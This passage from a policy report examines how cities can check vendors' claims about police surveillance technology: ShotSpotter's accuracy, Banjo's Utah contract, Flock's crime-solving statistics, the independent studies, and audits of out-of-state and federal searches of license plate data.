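Critics who treat every unconfirmed alert as false are assuming the first row, while the vendor's claim requires something close to the last. But even the last row is hard to reconcile with the claim, because the 47 unfounded alerts alone are 5% of the total, ten times the 0.5% that SoundThinking gives as its limit for false alarms across all customers. New York may have had an unusually bad month, or some of the 47 may be missing from the company's error log.

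New York's contract sets a target of 90%, calculated as follows:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A false alarm counts as an alert sent, so it raises the score. In January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, and the police knew of 20 shootings that it had missed or dismissed, so it scored 84%. With another 78 false alarms, it would have scored 90% and met the target. There is no evidence that the company did this, but the formula gives it an incentive to send doubtful alerts. SoundThinking (2024) nevertheless called the target a "90% accuracy rate" in a letter to the comptroller.

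### The company's reply

SoundThinking objects that missing evidence doesn't make an alert false. In its letter, the company points out that revolvers do not eject shell casings, that casings can stay inside a car, and that some gunmen pick them up. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and police often cannot get private video at night. The company also sent recordings from alerts that New York police never confirmed, and it says the gunshots in them are obvious. These are good arguments against reading Chicago's figure as a false alarm rate of 91%. But the company chose the recordings, so they can't show how many of the other unconfirmed alerts were real.

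SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, which is circular when the question is whether the alert was right. The company's comparison with 911 calls is more useful. Officers who respond to a 911 call about gunfire also often find nothing, so a city could compare the share of those calls that lead to evidence with the share of ShotSpotter alerts that do, in the same neighborhoods and at the same hours.

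SoundThinking says the most important measure is whether victims get help sooner. By its own analysis, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did during the period of the city's review. If that is right, it is a serious argument for the system, even though it amounts to fewer than 2% of alerts. But the analysis relies on Chicago's dispatch records, and SoundThinking criticizes the inspector general's report for "incomplete and irreconcilable data" that came largely from those same records.

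The New York City Comptroller found that the first officers arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested a gap of about five minutes, but they included 911 calls about robberies and other emergencies. Police reply that the real advantage is larger because people may wait before calling, and SoundThinking adds that most gunfire never leads to a call. Both points are plausible. But officers also spent about 427 hours that June investigating alerts that they could not confirm or that proved unfounded. In Chicago, the inspector general also found that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers viewed the people there.

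A city can use a trial to better measure how accurate a gunshot detection system is. Police can fire test shots at known times and places and set off fireworks nearby, without warning the company's reviewers. They can also return in daylight to the sites of 100 randomly chosen unconfirmed alerts, search again for casings and ask for private video. If they find proof of gunfire at 30, probably at least 21% of all the unconfirmed alerts were real. The other 70 could also have been real, but the city would know much more than it does from a patrol officer's first search in the dark.

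### Banjo and the missing artificial intelligence

In 2019, the Utah attorney general's office awarded Banjo a $20.7 million contract, according to KSL's *Audit* (2021). The company's product, Live Time, was supposed to use artificial intelligence to detect emergencies in streams of data, but that basic description turned out to be doubtful. Banjo suspended the work in April 2020 after reports that its founder had been involved with a Ku Klux Klan group in his youth.

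The attorney general then asked the state auditor to examine the product, according to the Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021). The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that the auditor found Live Time lacked the artificial intelligence Banjo had claimed. The product seemed to be an enhanced dashboard that could help a skilled analyst.

Banjo had told the state that in a mock kidnapping, police took eight hours to find the child and its Live Time software took eight minutes. The attorney general's office accepted this claim without checking it. Even without access to Banjo's code, officials could have asked for the records of the exercise, or chosen one of their own closed cases and watched the software work through it.

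The auditor also concluded that Banjo's Live Time system appeared to lack the algorithmic sophistication to pose a risk of discrimination, according to Utah Policy's *State Auditor announces the release of a review of Banjo, Inc*. But its access to some public safety systems fell short of industry practice and should not have been allowed. A product can therefore contain much less artificial intelligence than its seller claims and still put the data it receives at risk. A state commission published purchasing principles and questions for vendors in February 2021, too late for this contract. By the time the audit came out, Banjo's website was down and its company registration had expired.

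SoundThinking still sells ShotSpotter, which its *Gunshot Detection Technology* calls the company's leading gunshot detection product. Newer police analysis platforms that search many kinds of records at once, such as Flock Nova, are closer to what Banjo offered than to PredPol's forecasts. A city can test them much as Utah could have tested Live Time. The city would choose 20 or 30 closed cases without the vendor's help and give the platform the records that detectives had at the start of each one. A second group of detectives would work the same cases with their existing tools. The city should record wrong leads as well as the time each group takes, because a fast result is no help if it names the wrong person.

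## Testing claims that a system solves or reduces crime

A license plate reader can read every plate correctly and still have no effect on crime. Police might have caught the same people without it, and car thefts might have fallen anyway. This makes claims about results harder to check than claims about accuracy. Flock's best-known claims about results also mean different things depending on whether the company writes "used", "supported" or "solved".

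### Three claims that sound alike

| Claim | What a city has to compare | Common evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Police used the system in a case | Nothing, since the case file or search log is enough | A total that doesn't define "used" |
| Police needed the system to solve the case | Similar cases that detectives worked without it | A collection of success stories |
| The system lowered crime | Crime over the same period in similar places without it | A fall in crime after installation |

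*From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Flock runs a searchable website of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its products to find suspects, vehicles or missing people. The 337 stolen cars that Los Angeles police recovered in two months are also a count of successes. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, went further when he told Fortune that the company helps solve crimes "that would otherwise go unsolved". The website can't support that claim because it omits unsuccessful searches and similar cases that detectives solved without a camera.

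Critics can also choose an unhelpful measure. An audit in Austin calculated arrests per scan, which will be tiny for any plate reader because nearly all the cars it scans belong to people the police aren't looking for.

### The 10% claim

In February 2024, Flock Safety announced that its technology solves 10% of reported crime in the United States. The company's announcement, *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024), estimates the total at over 700,000 crimes a year by extending the study's results to all Flock customers. Flock says the data came from a survey of those customers between April and June 2023. The company combined departments' clearance data with FBI crime figures. Police clear a crime when they arrest and charge someone, or when they could have done so but for something outside their control, such as the suspect's death. The company then used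 regression, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while accounting for other recorded factors.

Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime…* quotes findings that one more camera per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1% increase in the clearance rate. For a department with 100 officers, that means 100 more cameras. If the effect is proportional, 20 more would be associated with an increase of less than 2%. The result is also only a correlation, since departments that buy many cameras may have more money or fewer cases per detective, and a regression can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

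Both of the paper's authors worked for Flock. IPVM notes that the paper thanks two criminologists, Johnny Nhan and Richard Helfers, for "consultation". In a press release carried by SecurityInformed, Flock instead said that independent experts had overseen and "validated" the research. Koebler (2024) reports in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that Nhan later said he "personally would have done things much differently". Nhan also said that Flock had brought him and Helfers in late.

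The two academics were planning another paper, and emails that Koebler obtained show that Flock recommended which police departments they should approach. They switched from statistics to interviews for that paper because Nhan found police departments' information "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful analysis. The 10% claim depends on the same kind of information. This may be its most serious problem, and better statistical analysis could not have fixed it.

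### The million crimes

Flock's newer figures come from Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), a survey of nearly 700 police customers about their work in 2025. Departments that track the cases Flock helped with reported their counts, and the others estimated a percentage. From 307 estimates, the company concluded that Flock had assisted in about 20% of the cases its customers cleared. It weighted the answers by each department's crimes and clearances, so a large city counted for more than a small town. The weighting makes the average more representative, but the answers are still the departments' own estimates. Flock compared the respondents with its customers only by population size, and departments that like the cameras may well have been more willing to answer.

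The million is a looser figure than the 20% because it also includes cases in which officers only searched Flock, help given to neighboring departments, and uses of drones and other products. To support this figure, the company took the number of plate searches in 2025 and subtracted estimated shares for traffic matters, typing errors and witnesses who misremembered a plate.

Flock's CEO, Langley, claimed that the company's technology had "solved" a million crimes. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) concludes that the company's own method undercuts his claim, and adds that Flock has made unsupported or inconsistent statistical claims before.

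Simple arithmetic supports CBS. Flock estimates that its customers' jurisdictions have at least 40% of the country's crime. If it assisted in 20% of the cases cleared there, it assisted in about 8% of cleared cases nationwide. For that share to reach a million, American police would have to clear about 12.5 million cases a year. But Flock claimed in 2024 that 700,000 crimes were 10% of the total, which implies that people reported only about 7 million crimes a year. The newer survey may count more types of offense, which would narrow the gap. Even so, most of the million are probably cases that police did not clear with Flock's help.

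The same figures undermine the 10% claim. Even if police had solved every reported crime in the places Flock serves, 20% of those crimes would be only about 8% of the national total. If police solved a quarter of them, Flock's share would be 2%. Help to neighboring departments would raise that share, but hardly enough to reach 10%. Flock's Josh Thomas went further on a GBH program, saying that police solve 20 to 25% of all reported crime with the technology. He may have confused reported crimes with solved ones.

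In its published response to such objections, Flock describes the totals as "directional estimates rather than audited totals", meant to show a rough scale. It calls its method a starting point and invites researchers to criticize it. Its survey report says that Flock "supported" a million investigations, and Langley (2026) also uses "supported" in *Safety Is a Fundamental Right*. Flock's response is a reasonable defense of that written claim, but not of the word "solved". The figure also predates the survey. In a 2025 profile quoted in Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime*, Langley estimated that the cameras help solve a million crimes a year.

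The figure of 10,000 missing people is also a projection. When Flock repeatedly resampled the departments in its data, the estimates ranged from 8,000 to 19,600. That range measures how much the estimate depends on which departments responded, but not whether they counted correctly.

### How a fall in crime can disappear

Flock also writes that its estimate fits the FBI's preliminary finding that violent crime fell 9.3% nationally in 2025. Ingraham (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, objects to this kind of argument in *How Flock is trying to take credit for the post-pandemic crime drop*. A national figure combines places that have cameras with places that don't, so it can't show what effect the cameras had.

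Local figures can be misleading in the same way. After a year with Flock cameras in part of Cobb County, Georgia, robberies and burglaries were each 45% below their three-year average, according to the Justice Department's COPS Office. This compares the area only with its own past, so the drop may have had other causes. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* argues the opposite but has the same weakness, because Atlanta's clearance rates might have fallen further without the cameras.

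In this invented example, a city installs cameras and car thefts fall by a fifth:

| Place | Thefts in the year before | Thefts in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with cameras | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| Nearby towns without cameras | 500 | 400 | −20% |

The vendor could truthfully say that thefts fell 20% after installation, from 200 to 160. But thefts in the nearby towns also fell 20%. If the city had followed the same trend, it would have had 160 thefts without the cameras, so their estimated effect is zero. If thefts in the nearby towns had fallen only 10%, the city could have expected 180, and the cameras might have prevented 20 thefts, or 11% of the expected total.

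Comparing a city with nearby towns can misstate the effect of its cameras. If the cameras drive thieves into those towns, thefts there rise and the comparison overstates the benefit. If thieves avoid the whole area, thefts fall in those towns too, and the comparison understates the benefit. An evaluator should therefore include some similar towns farther away. Cities also tend to buy cameras after a year of unusually high crime, and crime often falls after such a year even without cameras, so the comparison towns should have had a similar rise beforehand.

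### What independent studies have found

The two best-known randomized trials tested license plate readers on patrol cars, before fixed cameras became common. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of program ratings, describes both. In 2010, Cynthia Lum, Christopher Koper and colleagues identified 30 small areas with a lot of car theft in northern Virginia and sent officers with plate readers to 15 of them, chosen at random. They found no significant difference in car theft or other crime between those areas and the other 15 over the next 30 days. The trial used four officers working 30 days each, so it was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

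In Mesa, Arizona, Bruce Taylor, Koper and Daniel Woods randomly divided 117 routes that car thieves commonly drove into three groups. A car theft unit patrolled 45 routes with plate readers and 45 while checking plates by hand, and the other 27 got ordinary patrols. With the readers, the unit checked eight to ten times as many plates as it did by hand, got nearly three times as many hits for stolen vehicles and recovered twice as many, according to Criminal Justice Online (2015). But in the two weeks after the patrols, car theft did not differ significantly between the routes with readers and those with hand checks.

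CrimeSolutions rates the technology "Ineffective" based on these trials. A council shouldn't apply that rating directly to fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day and store reads that detectives can search later.

Koper and Lum's *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (2019) compared how often and how quickly detectives in one city closed cases before and after the installation of a fixed network of nearly 100 readers. Clearances for car theft and robbery improved, particularly where police had concentrated the readers, but the improvements were not statistically significant once the study accounted for other differences between cases. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* identifies the city as Charlotte, North Carolina, and notes that it was also running a real-time crime center and many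 ordinary cameras. *LPR Deployment in the Field*, from Koper and Lum's own center at George Mason University (CEBCP), reports tentative evidence of modest gains in clearing these crimes.

Atlantic City, New Jersey, put fixed license plate readers on every road into and out of the city. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology*, found fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes afterward, but no reduction in violent crime overall. They compared the city with its own earlier trend, not with other cities. According to Reason Foundation, the city also began a separate crime-fighting program in the same month, so nobody can tell which of the two caused the declines.

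The best evidence for fixed cameras is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, who summarize it in City Journal. They used one vendor's records to find the month each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera, then compared FBI data for those agencies with data for about 1,800 others (Reason Foundation gives 3,108 comparison jurisdictions). Vehicle thefts fell about 11% relative to the comparison agencies in the first year. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, so a general drop in crime is an unlikely explanation.

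Clearances of vehicle thefts rose about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras were turned on. Departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, according to the study, which doesn't attribute the whole increase to the cameras. The same problem could affect the 11% figure. Extra detectives assigned to car theft would also reduce car theft without reducing burglary, so the comparison with other property crime can't rule out the effect of a broader push.

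Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports that the effect was concentrated in places that previously had the most car theft. Cameras may help most where there are more thieves to deter, but these places are also the most likely to have had an unusually bad period, after which theft would tend to fall even without cameras. The 11% effect is still a serious result and far better evidence than the company's survey.

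The paper also shows how much it can matter whether a system was needed in a case or only used. In Flock's survey, 42% of departments said the company's technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen vehicles recovered, but the typical recovered vehicle came back about six hours sooner. The results don't contradict each other, because the two groups of departments differ. But they suggest that police would have recovered many of the cars in Flock's count anyway, a little later.

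Flock says the survey points "in the same direction" as the paper. That is fair for car theft in general but not for recoveries.

### An evaluation a mid-sized city could afford

A city that has not yet installed its cameras can install them in stages and compare crime in the areas that have them with crime in the areas still waiting. For example, it could divide itself into 12 areas and draw lots to decide which four get cameras immediately, which four after six months, and which four after a year. Drawing lots stops police from putting the first cameras wherever crime has just peaked.

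This design is better at measuring thefts than solved cases, because a camera on one side of town can help solve a theft on the other. For clearance rates, the city also needs to compare itself with similar cities that have no cameras.

The evaluator should publish a list of the main outcomes it will measure before any cameras are installed, such as reported vehicle thefts and the share of thefts and robberies that police clear by arrest within 90 days. An evaluator who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look significant by chance.

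Chance also makes it hard for one city to tell whether a system reduced crime. In a city with 1,000 car thefts a year, chance alone can move the count by about 9% in either direction from one year to the next, so an 11% fall would be only slightly more than chance could explain. With 200 thefts a year, chance can move the count by about 20%. *Estimating the Effects of Police Technology Using Quasi-Experimental Methods* (2017) warns that many past trials were too small to measure a technology's potential. Several cities could pool their results, or one could join a project like the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*.

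**Reading case files** is the cheapest way to find out whether police needed the cameras. The evaluator randomly selects 200 solved cases in which detectives used the system. Two reviewers from outside the detective unit read each file to determine whether the detective had a suspect before the search, and whether the plate record supplied the name or only confirmed it. At half an hour per file for each reviewer, this takes about 200 hours in total. If the camera supplied the decisive lead in 60 cases, the share is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The share that needed the camera is probably lower, since detectives might have found some of those suspects another way.

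The reviewers can do this only if search records can be matched to case files. Mourtgos and Adams report that fewer than 3% of searches in one Missouri city were tied to a criminal case. A city that wants an evaluation should therefore require a case number for every investigative search from the first day.

**Cost per additional case solved** is the system's cost divided by the number of cases police would not have solved without it, rather than by the number in which they used it. Suppose a system costs $300,000 a year, including staff time, in a city with 1,000 vehicle thefts a year. Nationally, police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, which would be 82 of the city's 1,000. If the system increased that number by 16%, police would clear about 95, or 13 more, at a cost of about $23,000 each.

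| What the city divides the cost by | Number per year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which police used the cameras (assumed) | 300 | $1,000 |
| Additional vehicle thefts solved | 13 | About $23,000 |
| Vehicle thefts prevented, at 11% | 110 | About $2,700 |

The last two rows make the generous assumption that the cameras caused all of both effects that Mourtgos and Adams measured. But they leave out any benefit for other crimes, so the city should add those cases before it decides. It can then ask how many more cases it would solve if it spent the $300,000 on detectives. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* that results depend heavily on how a department uses a technology, which is a good reason not to borrow another city's cost per case.

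The city itself should pay the evaluator, perhaps a university criminologist, and the vendor should have no say over which areas or cases the evaluator studies. The contract should guarantee the evaluator access to installation dates and search records, and the right to publish the results, whatever they are. Vendors can work with such terms. Flock says it supplied the installation data for the 2026 paper but neither funded the research nor influenced its design.

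Cities that have already installed cameras can't stagger the installation to test their effect, but researchers can compare cities that are now switching their cameras off with similar cities that are keeping them. If the cameras prevent about a tenth of vehicle thefts, thefts should rise in the first group relative to the second. San Diego's police lost access to their plate readers in November 2026, so the first full year of figures will be available after November 2027.

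## Checking who can search the data

A city can find out who searches its plate reader data by checking the system's search log. This takes much less time than learning whether the readers reduce theft, which may require years of crime figures. Some police departments have never opened the log, relying instead on their settings and on the vendor's assurance that customers control their own data. In Mountain View, California, and Pflugerville, Texas, records eventually showed that hundreds of agencies had searched the data without the city's approval.

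### Four routes into the data

One lookup can cover the cameras of hundreds of agencies, and an outsider can gain access to their data in four ways.

In one-to-one sharing, one agency asks another for access, and the second agency accepts. Boulder, Colorado, requires a supervisor to approve each request, according to the City of Boulder's *Flock Safety* page.

Statewide and national lookup open a city's cameras to every participating agency at once. Phil Neff, a University of Washington researcher, told The Spokesman-Review that national lookup is "just a single checkbox". To use it, a department must let other participating agencies across the country search its own cameras. Police have a sensible reason to turn it on. The police chief of SeaTac, Washington, told his council that lookup lets officers follow a crime across state lines (Sinclair, 2025).

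Local officers can also search on behalf of federal agents. A user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two plate searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason, according to Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025). Some officers instead lend federal agents a login. In April 2025, a federal agent used a Loveland, Colorado, police account to run 26 immigration-related searches of Denver's data, The Colorado Sun reports.

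Finally, a vendor can give a federal agency its own account, as Flock did in 2025.

| Route | What opens it | Who controls it | What the city's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one sharing | A request that the other agency accepts | Administrators at both agencies | The outside agency's name |
| Statewide or national lookup | One setting | The police department, though the vendor can switch it off for a whole state | Agencies that searched, but not those that could have |
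| Search for a federal agent | Nothing, if the local agency already has access | The officer at the keyboard | The local agency's name, and the federal purpose only if the officer types it |
| Federal account | The vendor creates it, then the agency uses sharing or lookup | The vendor first, then the city | The federal agency's name |

Log entries are often incomplete. *Agency Records*, a page on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, breaks down one agency's released logs. All 59,490 records include the time of the search, about 95% include a reason, and 39% include a case number. Some of the gaps may come from the format of the logs, since two of the 11 releases had no case numbers. Collins (2026), in *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'*, reports that officers around the country have entered bogus reasons.

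Even a complete log entry can't show whether the account's owner ran the search, or whether an officer later emailed the result to someone else. The log also leaves out cameras that the city doesn't own. The Texas state police run hundreds of Flock cameras and share the data with thousands of users, according to The Texas Tribune, so residents' cars can still be in the system after a Texas city closes its own network.

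### The federal pilot of 2025

In 2025, Flock told the public that immigration agencies could not search its network directly, and later had to correct the statement. That May, 404 Media had reported that local police were searching the network on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had no account of its own.

The Denver television station 9News then obtained records showing that Loveland police were sharing their plate data with Border Patrol. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*, Flock responded that Border Patrol was not a customer and was not on the nationwide network, but had a one-to-one arrangement with Loveland. Flock also said that immigration agencies did not have direct access. Langley told the Colorado press that the company had no federal contracts.

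In August, 9News reported that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, did have direct access, through a pilot program. *Flock admits federal immigration agents have direct access to tracking data* (2025), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, says this came out through a local police chief whom Flock had earlier reassured about federal agencies. Denver cut off Loveland's access to its cameras while it looked into the arrangement.

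The pilot was also far larger than a deal with one Colorado town. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One of the departments said it had not known it was sharing with CBP.

Illinois found the same access through an audit. In June 2025, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that a Texas sheriff had obtained plate data from Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, while looking for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said he was helping her worried family find her. Giannoulias ordered a sample audit of data sharing at 12 local police agencies, WAND reports. The audit found that CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras, and he ordered Flock to shut it off. Giannoulias also said that Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot,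 according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*.

On August 25, the day Giannoulias announced the finding, Langley (2025) wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock had run limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, aimed at human trafficking and fentanyl, and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Langley said the company had paused the pilots and would now label federal users as federal and not add them to statewide or nationwide lookup.

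That promise suggests that federal users had been in lookup before, which would make Flock's earlier statement about the nationwide network false. Langley still maintained that Flock had no contract with the Department of Homeland Security. A free trial may not involve a contract, so his earlier answer could have been literally true but badly misleading. If Giannoulias was right about the leadership, the inaccuracies were probably inadvertent, but that would mean the company had been reassuring cities about access it had not checked.

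Flock's later account is less frank. In *Critical public safety technology*, a column in The Denver Gazette, company co-founder Paige Todd writes that it "has never been true" that Flock shared data with federal immigration authorities. She then describes the two pilots and apologizes for how the company handled them. She argues that local agencies had to opt in before anyone could see their data. That may be true in a narrow sense, but a department that had opted in to national lookup had no way of knowing that Border Patrol was among the agencies given access.

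### What the Washington logs added

The UW Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (October 2025) used audit logs from public records requests to distinguish deliberate sharing from sharing that departments had not authorized. At least eight Washington agencies had opened their networks directly to Border Patrol at some point in 2025, which the researchers call the "front door". Border Patrol had also apparently searched the networks of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it, which they call the "back door". In a few "side door" cases, local officers ran searches on behalf of federal immigration agencies, probably in violation of state law.

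The researchers were not certain how the back door worked. Neff thought national lookup was the most likely explanation, and Langley's August promise fits that explanation well. In a statement quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams*, Flock said that there is no back door and that every customer has "complete control" over sharing. It also complained that the researchers had not contacted it before publishing, which is a fair criticism of the report. However, Flock's reply doesn't explain why ten departments' logs contained searches by an agency they had never chosen to give access to.

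Several Washington agencies, including those in Everett and Kent, refused all or part of the researchers' requests. They argued that the logs were not public records because the agencies had never consulted them, which amounts to admitting that nobody was checking the searches. Denver released its logs, but ACLU of Colorado's *Flock ICE Statement* (2025) criticizes the city for withholding them for more than three months. Council members received redacted copies in July 2025, more than a year after the first search of Denver's cameras for ICE.

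### Mountain View and Santa Cruz

Mountain View had tried to prevent this. Its policy required police to approve each outside agency individually, and the city says it worked with Flock from the start to design a program that prohibited sharing outside California.

An internal police audit in Mountain View found two failures. The first was that a nationwide search setting was on from August to November 2024, when the city had one camera running. The federal bodies that got in included two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, an Air Force base in Virginia and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area, according to *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (Hassan, 2026). The second was that statewide lookup was open on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. The Mountain View Voice, in a story republished by San José Spotlight (2026),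 counted about 600,000 searches by more than 250 unapproved agencies between December 2024 and December 2025.

The city and Flock disagree about who opened the data. The city says that Flock turned on the nationwide setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. About statewide lookup, it says only that the feature did not operate within the controls the city had set. "We had not set it up," Police Chief Mike Canfield told the council. Flock answered that sharing settings are "always under the control of the agency".

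A configuration history would show who switched on national lookup in Mountain View. Without one, Flock's answer is hard to accept as a general rule, because the company has since switched off national lookup for every California agency itself. The police were therefore not the only ones able to change the setting, though this doesn't prove that Flock switched it on in Mountain View. The council voted unanimously in February 2026 to end the contract, under which the city had paid $154,650.

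Flock's explanation to Santa Cruz was much closer to Mountain View's version. Santa Cruz told Fortune that, according to a notice from Flock, the company's system design had unintentionally let agencies outside California search the city's data, in violation of two state laws (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*). If the city's account is accurate, Santa Cruz could have chosen its settings carefully and still broken the law.

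The council voted 6-1 in January 2026 to drop Flock. The police chief had credited the system with helping to make 26 arrests in 15 months, and several members wanted police to have some kind of plate reader, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026). They objected mainly to the vendor and to the possibility that immigration agents would use the data.

### Pflugerville

City officials in Pflugerville had assured residents that nationwide sharing was off. Sam Aly, a resident, later requested the city's search records under the Texas Public Information Act and discovered the scale of outside searches before the police did. The records for February 16 to August 15, 2026, showed 5,078 searches by Pflugerville police and 1,597,918 by 459 outside agencies, according to Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026).

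Pflugerville council member Jonathan Coffman wrote that the city manager had told him staff had set the system to block both statewide and national sharing. "It happened anyway," he added, in a post quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. A city spokesperson said Flock had disclosed a bug that let Pflugerville's records come up in national searches. The software seems to be at fault here, although both statements come from the city's side.

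The total of 1.6 million searches makes the problem look worse than it is, partly because it includes searches by the 83 agencies the city had approved. Also, when an officer elsewhere searches a whole network for one plate, every city on that network logs a search, even if the officer wasn't looking for data from Pflugerville in particular. Over six months, the total averages about 19 searches a day per agency. Reporters traced at least 865 of the searches to named agencies outside Texas. The number of agencies is more damaging, because at least 376 of the 459 that searched the data had no permission to do so.

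The city could not have discovered this from the reports it normally received. Flock's public page for Pflugerville listed 78 organizations with access, all of them in Texas. The spokesperson said in Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies* that Flock's monthly dashboard reports to the police showed searches only by the department and authorized agencies. The records Aly requested showed sharing beyond the intended access that these two sources described.

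The council voted unanimously to end the agreement. Police Chief Willie Richards called plate readers a valuable tool but said his department had lost confidence in the vendor's ability to meet its privacy standards.

### Who answers to the law

California's plate reader law, SB 34, bars public agencies from sharing the data "except to another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta interprets this as allowing sharing only with agencies in California, and told police so in guidance in October 2023.

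El Cajon, near San Diego, kept sharing data with other states. Bonta sued the city on October 3, 2025, alleging that it was sharing with police in at least 26 states. In a later motion, he put the number of out-of-state agencies at more than 100, according to ABC 10 News' *California AG continues legal battle against El Cajon*.

The opposing argument has some merit. In 2022, Escondido's city attorney argued that police in another state also count as a "public agency" under the law (inewsource, 2025). The law's sponsor and Bonta disagree, and Escondido changed its practice. No ruling has settled the question in El Cajon's case, which was still in court in October 2026 (Coffey, 2026, *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*).

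Bonta sued the city, not Flock. El Cajon shared its data knowingly, so the case doesn't cover what happens to a city whose vendor opened the data without telling it. But Mountain View's police chief acknowledged that out-of-state access there had violated state law, even though he said his department had not set it up. A city attorney should therefore assume that a vendor's role in a violation won't excuse the city.

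Residents may find it harder to sue under SB 34 because a California appeals court, in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, required plaintiffs to show "actual harm". In September 2026, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the state's Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing that mass data collection is itself the harm (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*). If the requirement stands, enforcement will depend more on the attorney general and on cities that check themselves. Flock also faces a class action, filed in February 2026, over alleged sharing of Californians' data with other states and the federal government.

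The Illinois law forbids sharing plate data for the purpose of enforcing immigration or abortion laws, according to Capitol News Illinois. To check its compliance, an Illinois city therefore has to know why each agency searched the data, as well as the agency names that would be enough for a California city under Bonta's reading of that state's law.

This made even the Illinois audit less clear-cut than its announcement made it sound. Giannoulias called CBP's access a clear violation. But he did not say the agency had been looking for immigration information, and Flock said it knew of no such searches, according to an Associated Press story carried by Denver7.

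His office soon found that police in Forest Park, who used a system from a second vendor, Motorola, had also shared data with CBP, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

### What Flock changed, and what audits have found since

For California agencies, Flock switched off national lookup, removed one-to-one sharing with agencies outside the state, and began blocking searches whose stated reason mentions immigration. In other states, Todd writes, a federal agency can no longer see that a local agency is on the platform unless the local agency chooses to be visible, and both agencies must approve any sharing. The system also permanently records every change to sharing settings, evidence that was missing in Mountain View's dispute.

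*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes further changes that came in August 2026. By January 1, every police customer must use a tool that flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until someone reviews them. Officers will have to enter a code from their own records system that ties each search to a case, with an override for emergencies. Cities will be able to limit outsiders' searches to the types of offense they choose. Flock is also cutting its standard retention period from 30 days to seven.

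The case codes are probably the most useful of these changes for an auditor, who can look up whether the case exists. An officer can still get past the offense filter by picking a different offense. A lawyer at the Institute for Justice called the package "window dressing" because police would still decide when to search. Better logs won't address that objection, which is an argument for requiring warrants. The changes should still make misuse easier to find in a city that keeps its cameras, provided the software works as described, but a bug exposed Pflugerville's data well after Flock had promised to fix its sharing controls.

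Some audits have found little or nothing wrong. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that searches in that California city were tied to legitimate police work and were all logged and traceable. No federal agency had access during the audit period. This is good evidence that a department can run the system within its rules. It is weaker evidence on whether another California agency searched the data for a federal one, because those searches would appear under the California agency's name.

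In a routine audit in May 2026, San Francisco police found that analysts working through a regional intelligence center had run 299 improper searches in about a year for federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The police said they had not identified ICE or the Department of Homeland Security among those agencies. The improper searches made up 0.005% of the total, which implies a total of about six million. The police chief cut off the center's access. Flock correctly pointed out that its software had not malfunctioned and that its logs had exposed the problem.

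### A log check, step by step

A city can do most of this with a spreadsheet or a simple database. Someone outside the unit that uses the cameras, such as the city auditor or the IT office, should run it.

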